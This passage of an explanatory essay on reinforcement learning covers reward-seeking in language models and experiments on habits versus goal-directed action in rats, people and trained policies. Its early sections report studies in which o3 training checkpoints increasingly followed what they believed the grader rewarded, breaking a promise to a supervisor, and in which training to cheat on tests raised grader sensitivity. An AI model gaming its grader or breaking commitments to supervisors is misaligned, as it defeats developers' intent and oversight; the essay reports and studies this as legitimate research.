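Training increases p only slightly because the model so rarely reasons about the grader, while the task-specific skill gets 99% of the practice. If that skill also reaches a 60% success rate before p has grown much, the difference in success disappears, and training no longer favours reasoning about the grader.

Training on more environments can change whether reward-seeking or task-specific skills develop first. Suppose that learning to reason about the grader in one environment carries over to each of the others at 10% of its strength, while task-specific skills carry over at only 1%. With 101 environments, the push towards reasoning about the grader in each is 1 + 100 × 0.10 = 11 times as strong as with one environment, but the task-specific skills improve only 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times as fast. Reward-seeking can then become dominant before those skills are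 strong enough to compete with it.

In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could win from a lower starting probability when there were more environments, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. This result depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic. They are that reasoning about the grader helps on average, that it transfers at least as well as the direct skills, and that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other. A reader pointed out in a comment that arithmetic probably transfers widely too, and it isn't reward-seeking. A greater variety of environments might therefore favour the general skills developers want at least as much as it favours attention to the grader.

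Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments about why traits spread, most of which have been qualitative so far. Van der Weij's team checked it on several models and training set-ups, whereas the essay's toy model was tested only in simulations.

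In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of a model saved at different stages of one reinforcement training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

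They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores the grader, believing that the grader rewards finishing shouldn't make it break the promise more often.

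| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues used 14 programming tests in which the documents gave different parties opposite style preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so better absorption of the documents can't easily explain the whole trend.

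The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and it comes from a single training run. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

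These measurements show that reward-seeking increased with the amount of training, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may fail to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets full reward in every new environment. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because agents that ignored it then lost reward. Adding environments doesn't penalize a model for following the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

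*Physics of RL* proposes a way to test how the variety of training environments affects reward-seeking. Researchers would first make a language model somewhat likely to reason about its grader, in environments where doing so helps. They would then train copies on one environment or on many, and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting probability when there are more environments.

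## How a trained policy differs from a habit

Suau and colleagues call their maze agents' shortcuts habits, and the fixed pecking sequences of Schwartz's pigeons look like habits too. Psychologists define a habit more strictly, as a response that a situation triggers whatever its outcome is currently worth. They test for one by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour continues, a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. Suau and colleagues changed the agents' route and Schwartz withheld the food, but neither change shows whether a learner would keep working for something it no longer valued.

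### A rat that no longer wants its food

Adams and Dickinson published the best-known version of the test in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats the same pellets and the experimenters make it sick with lithium chloride. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer produces pellets. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that withholding the food prevents further learning. The rat can't discover by pressing that the lever leads to something it now dislikes. It has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets made it ill.

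If the rat presses the lever less than a rat that still likes the pellets, its pressing is a *goal-directed action*. The rat must know that the lever produces pellets and take account of how much it wants them now. If the illness doesn't change how much it presses, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

After moderate training, rats press less for food they have come to dislike, but after extensive training, or *overtraining*, they keep pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a link between the surroundings and the response, until being in the chamber is enough to trigger pressing. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats with a disrupted prefrontal cortex also keep pressing for devalued food, as overtrained rats do.

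Overtraining doesn't always turn an action into a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic study in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods. Even after extensive training, the rats worked less for the food that had made them ill. Habits seem to form more easily when the animal has only one response to make and when rewards depend on elapsed time rather than the number of responses.

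Continued pressing is also ambiguous. The rat may still like the pellets a little, since rats can refuse food before their aversion to it is complete, or it may press to check whether the lever still works. A rat that was confused or had forgotten which lever produced which food would also fail the test without having a habit.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

For a long time, only one published experiment had shown the effect of overtraining in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat their fill of one of them. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

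De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and found no such effect in any of them. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. Thirty-three trials is not much practice, but two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's task and did not find the effect either.

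People may form habits in these experiments but find them easy to override. In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, Oh and Collins looked for habits in the first moments of a response. Students practised a set of key presses for 200 or 600 trials, then learned a second context in which two of the correct keys were swapped. The researchers measured how much more often students slipped back to the well-practised key than made the opposite mistake. Between half a second and one second into the response period, this measure was 0.17 higher in the group with more practice. After two and a half seconds, the difference was only 0.016.

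That pattern fits a habit that deliberate control soon suppresses. But the only clearly reliable part of the difference was that overtrained students made fewer mistakes in the *familiar* context. The study by Oh and Collins also had to exclude about half of its participants, and it changed the correct keys without devaluing any outcome.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits, as measured by a true devaluation test, with a phone app that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made the players less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards.

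### Two theories of what a habit stores

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that habits come from *model-free* learning, which stores an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring, and that goal-directed action comes from *model-based* learning, which predicts an action's outcome and then evaluates it. In their model, the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are more certain. Stored values need many trials to become reliable, which would explain why habits take over late. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray proposed instead that the brain works out an action's consequences only when the expected benefit outweighs the delay.

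For an action with an immediate outcome r, the stored value Q changes by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where α is the learning rate. Illness away from the lever doesn't change Q, because the rat wasn't pressing at the time. It can therefore dislike the pellets and still have a high stored value for pressing.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue in *Habits without values* (2019) that habits store no values at all. An action becomes more habitual each time the animal takes it, whatever the result. In the form that *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* gives, with a maximum strength of 1, each repetition changes the habit strength H by

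$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H).$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, pressing has a stored value of 1, and its habit strength is 0.5. An experimenter makes the pellets so unpleasant that they are worth −1 and, unlike in the standard test, lets one arrive after every press. After n presses the stored value is 2(0.9ⁿ) − 1 and the habit strength is 1 − 0.5(0.9ⁿ):

| Point in the experiment | Value by predicting the outcome | Stored value | Habit strength |
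|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After devaluation, before the next press | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After six more presses | −1 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| After seven more presses | −1 | −0.04 | 0.76 |

If resting is worth 0, a rat that predicts outcomes accurately never presses again. A rat that relies on stored values stops after seven presses. Habit strength rises with every press, so a rat guided by habit alone would never stop.

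The repetition theory therefore needs a goal-directed system that can overrule the habit. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which one action earned a reward half the time and another never did. After 1,000 trials, the two actions swapped reward rates. The goal-directed system soon favoured the newly rewarded action, but the habit system did so only after the simulated animal had chosen it consistently for some time.

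The stored-value and habit-strength theories both predict that an overtrained rat will keep pressing the lever at the start of a standard devaluation test. Pairing the food with illness changes neither the stored value of pressing nor its habit strength, so the test can show that pressing is insensitive to its outcome, but not which mechanism produced it.

### Evidence about the two theories

In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who rely more on model-free learning respond less well to devaluation. Ninety people played an online game in which they paid one cent to choose between two pictures. Each choice usually led to its own second picture, but 30% of the time it led to the other choice's second picture. The second picture sometimes produced a coin.

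These unusual transitions distinguish the two kinds of learning. If one of them leads to a coin, a model-free learner repeats its choice because that choice was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner switches because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the picture that produced the coin.

Participants played separate games for gold and silver coins. After 200 trials, they learned that one kind of coin no longer earned money, so they should have stopped paying to play for it. People whose earlier choices showed more model-based learning were better at stopping (p = 0.003). The strength of participants' model-free learning made no detectable difference (p = 0.95), although the 2005 theory suggests that stronger model-free learning should have made stopping harder.

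This is some evidence against equating habits with model-free learning, but everyone had the same amount of training, and 200 trials may have been too few to form a habit. Those who kept paying may just have been worse at planning. The phone-app study also found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, though only in an exploratory analysis.

Work on mice supports a separate role for repetition. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In one part of the brain, dopamine followed the pattern of a reward prediction error, the gap between the actual and expected reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose with the mouse's movements and didn't depend on the size of the reward.

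The movement signal shrank as the mice learned to make the same movement after the same sound, and it grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an *action prediction error*, the gap between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. The term 1 − H in the habit equation has the same role. When they stimulated dopamine release in the same region as the mice acted, the mice became more likely to repeat that action after the same sound.

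The mice couldn't learn from the repetition signal which action earned a reward. In the researchers' model, animals find the right action by learning from reward, and the repetition signal then makes that action more stable. The experiments show one way repetition can strengthen behaviour, but a tendency to repeat an action isn't the same as insensitivity to devaluation, which means continuing the action even after its reward has lost value.

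Evidence in people is similar. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a choice separately from how much reward it earned. Participants formed stronger habits for choices they made more often, and the strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

Animals may not need two separate systems to become less sensitive to devaluation. In Okitsu and Sakai (2026), *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, a simulated animal predicts the next few steps and uses a stored estimate for everything after them:

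$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{D}\gamma^\tau r_{t+\tau}+\gamma^{D+1}V(s_{t+D+1})\right].$$

Here D is how far ahead the animal looks, γ discounts later rewards, and V is the stored estimate. The animal learns quickly what happens next but needs many sessions to learn V. As a simplified example, suppose the next pellet is worth 1 and V contributes 0.5 early in training but 3 later. If the pellet's value drops to −1, the value of pressing falls from 1.5 to −0.5 early in training and from 4 to 2 later. If resting is worth 0, the animal stops pressing in the first case and continues in the second.

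Okitsu and Sakai trained the simulated animal for 1 to 40 half-hour sessions, then changed the value of its food from 1 to −1. The longer the animal had trained, the less this devaluation reduced its pressing, as happens in rats. This also happened when they switched off all learning before the test. The result shows that a single system can produce the pattern, although it doesn't show that rats use one.

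### What drives a trained policy

In one respect, policy-gradient training is closer to the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan than to the repetition theory. Each update depends on the advantage, so repeating an action strengthens it only when the result is better than expected. Once the corridor agent always steps right and its value estimates are accurate, the advantage of stepping right is zero, and further successes don't change the policy on average.

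A badly chosen baseline, the number that training subtracts from the reward, can make a trained policy more like a habit. Chung and colleagues' learner came to repeat a worthless option because of the size of its baseline, though the result looked like learning by repetition.

A trained policy also resembles the repetition theory in one way. Rewards shape a PPO policy network during training, but the network then chooses actions without using stored values or the critic that helped train it. DQN is closer to the 2005 theory because it compares stored values and picks the action with the highest one.

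Every policy turns an observation into a choice of action, so dependence on cues can't distinguish policies from habits. Eder and Dignath point out that goal-directed people also use cues, so the difference is one of degree. In their example, a man who drinks beer after work to get drunk would accept another alcoholic drink, but a man who does it from habit wants a beer at that time and place, even when he isn't thirsty. The Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle relied on a fragile cue, but that alone doesn't show whether they were acting to return the ball.

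### A frozen policy and a worthless reward

Rats keep learning during a test, which is why the experimenters withhold food. Engineers usually freeze a trained policy's weights before testing it, so bad outcomes no longer change them. In the earlier example, a frozen value would stay at 1 after seven unpleasant outcomes. The policy's behaviour can still change if the network has a memory, as AdA's behaviour did from one trial to the next.

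Suppose an engineer trains a policy to collect coins, freezes it, and changes the reward for a coin from 1 to 0 in the training program. The policy keeps collecting coins. The reward was never one of its inputs, so the same screen still produces the same action probabilities, and the policy's behavior isn't evidence of a habit. The rat in the devaluation test has been ill after eating the pellets. The policy is more like a rat that has never been ill, and we wouldn't call that rat's pressing a habit just because an experimenter had decided that the pellets were worthless.

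A system that clearly plans would fail this test too. KataGo searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. If its developers decided that winning no longer mattered but did not change the program, it would keep looking for winning moves.

A policy can pass a devaluation test without planning. Experimenters often devalue food by letting an animal eat its fill. Suppose a policy receives the agent's hunger level as an input and has been trained at many levels. It can learn to ignore food when the agent is full because doing so earned more reward in training, without predicting the results of actions.

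A fair test therefore has to give the policy information about the devaluation in a form it can use, and should check that the information had an effect. Gillan and colleagues did this by giving participants four seconds to collect any coins they liked, to see whether they avoided the worthless ones. To show that overtraining is responsible, the experimenter also needs a briefly trained copy that responds to the devaluation.

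A policy with frozen weights can still respond to a change in the value of a reward. Okitsu and Sakai's simulated animal did so with all learning switched off, because the value of the food was a separate number that it used to make each choice.

### Planning after model-free training

The term "model-free" describes how a policy learned, not necessarily how the finished network chooses its actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without being given a model of the game. They found signs of plans in the network's internal activity and traced how the plans formed. When they altered this activity, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

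The plans appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before acting. The network had learned a method that strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. These findings are good evidence against treating every model-free policy as a set of habits. They don't show that the agent could respond to a change in what it should value, because an agent can plan towards a fixed goal.

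In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO to survive in a simulated landscape with food, water and predators. The networks had recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. In new landscapes, with their weights frozen, the agents first explored widely, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They favoured places where they had seen more cows, which they could eat, and avoided those where they had met more predators.

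The researchers could also use the network's internal state to estimate where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, but only if training had included an extra objective of predicting the agent's own position. Even then, an accurate estimate doesn't prove that the agent had a plan, since an agent following a fixed route would also be easy to predict. The choices between feeding places are stronger evidence of flexibility because they depended on what had happened in that particular landscape.

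### Telling a language model that an outcome is worthless

An experimenter can tell a language model in words that an outcome has been devalued, which is not possible with rats or most game-playing agents. De Wit and colleagues did the same with people by telling them that one wrist was safe. If a model stops pursuing an outcome after reading that the outcome is worthless, the text has changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

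There is some evidence that language models can plan using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite an experiment in which GPT-3's choices in a task described in text showed signs of such planning.

The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested also changed their behaviour when invented documents changed their beliefs about the grader, and this effect was much larger in late versions than in early ones. In rats, by contrast, longer training tends to make behaviour less sensitive to an outcome's value.

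The comparison with the rats is only suggestive. The documents changed which action would earn a reward, not how much the reward was worth, and the researchers instilled the beliefs through further training. The models had also trained on many tasks, while the rats had repeated one response. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement training simply stamps in responses.

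### The words "agent" and "reward"

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that calling a trained system an "agent" presumes that it plans and has goals before anyone has looked inside the network. Researchers were already using the term in 1995, long before today's large networks, so it doesn't reflect a discovery about what training produces. Turner prefers "policy", which means only that the system turns observations into action probabilities.

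Turner also objects to the word "reward", because it suggests something pleasant that the system will try to get, and prefers "reinforcement". In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a number that helps determine how the parameters change. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement training can organise a pretrained model's abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he objects to treating this as true by definition.

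Changing the vocabulary has drawbacks. One reader replied that it is easy enough to say that an agent need not plan, and that replacing such a common term would cause confusion. The reader added that behaviourists use "reinforcement" only for consequences that make behaviour more likely. Their word for consequences that make it less likely is "punishment", which is just as loaded as "reward".

The same caution applies to "habit", which suggests that a policy has *no* current goal. Whichever word we use, finding out whether a policy has a goal takes an experiment. The o3 results suggest that some models do learn to act on what their grader rewards, but this is a finding about those models and doesn't follow from calling the number a reward.

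### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber want to understand compulsive behaviour in people, and they propose a devaluation experiment for an AI agent. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to keep responding for outcomes that an experimenter has told them are worthless. These patients may have unusually strong habits, or they may be worse at using their knowledge of outcomes to guide their actions.

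The experiment uses reward to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and the other for much longer, on which response to make to each cue. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. That phase should present the outcome without the original response, as when the rats ate their pellets away from the lever. Otherwise the agent could learn directly to stop responding. The final test gives no feedback.

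Schulz and Scheuber add a test of whether the agent knows which outcome each response earns. They also propose silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses. The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of outcomes | Effect of silencing the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both copies ignore devaluation to a similar extent | Impaired | The agent still ignores devaluation |
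| Excess habit | Only the copy with long training ignores devaluation | Intact | The agent responds to devaluation again |

A language model's behaviour alone could mislead, because its pretraining text includes descriptions of habits and it might reproduce the expected pattern from those. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose giving a copy that has not had the reinforcement training a written account of it, to see whether the copy behaves the same way. Silencing the link gives better evidence because the text stays the same while the network changes. But the experimenter must be able to separate the habitual part of the network from the goal-directed part, and there may be no such division.

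Schulz and Scheuber present the experiment as a worked example and haven't run it. Nobody else appears to have published a run either, though researchers have done related tests.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced one such test, in which an agent first learns to head for the better of two goals. The rewards then change so that the other goal is better, but the agent gets new experience only near the first one. An adaptive agent should now head for the other goal from everywhere, including places it hasn't visited since the change. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) warns that the amount of further training an agent needs to do this is weak evidence of whether it uses a model, since better exploration could also reduce that amount.

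*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) varied the length of training. A simulated agent had between 100 and 2,000 trials with a lever that gave a reward of 1 half the time, then 750 trials in which the lever gave no reward and resting gave a larger reward than before. The experimenters measured how often the agent still pressed the lever at the end. This tests how well an agent relearns, whereas a devaluation test has to measure its behaviour before it can relearn anything.

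Okitsu and Sakai's simulation comes closest, since they varied the length of training and tested devaluation with learning switched off. But they built their system to explain animal behaviour and gave it a separate number for the value of food. A game-playing network or a language model has no such number that an experimenter can change directly.
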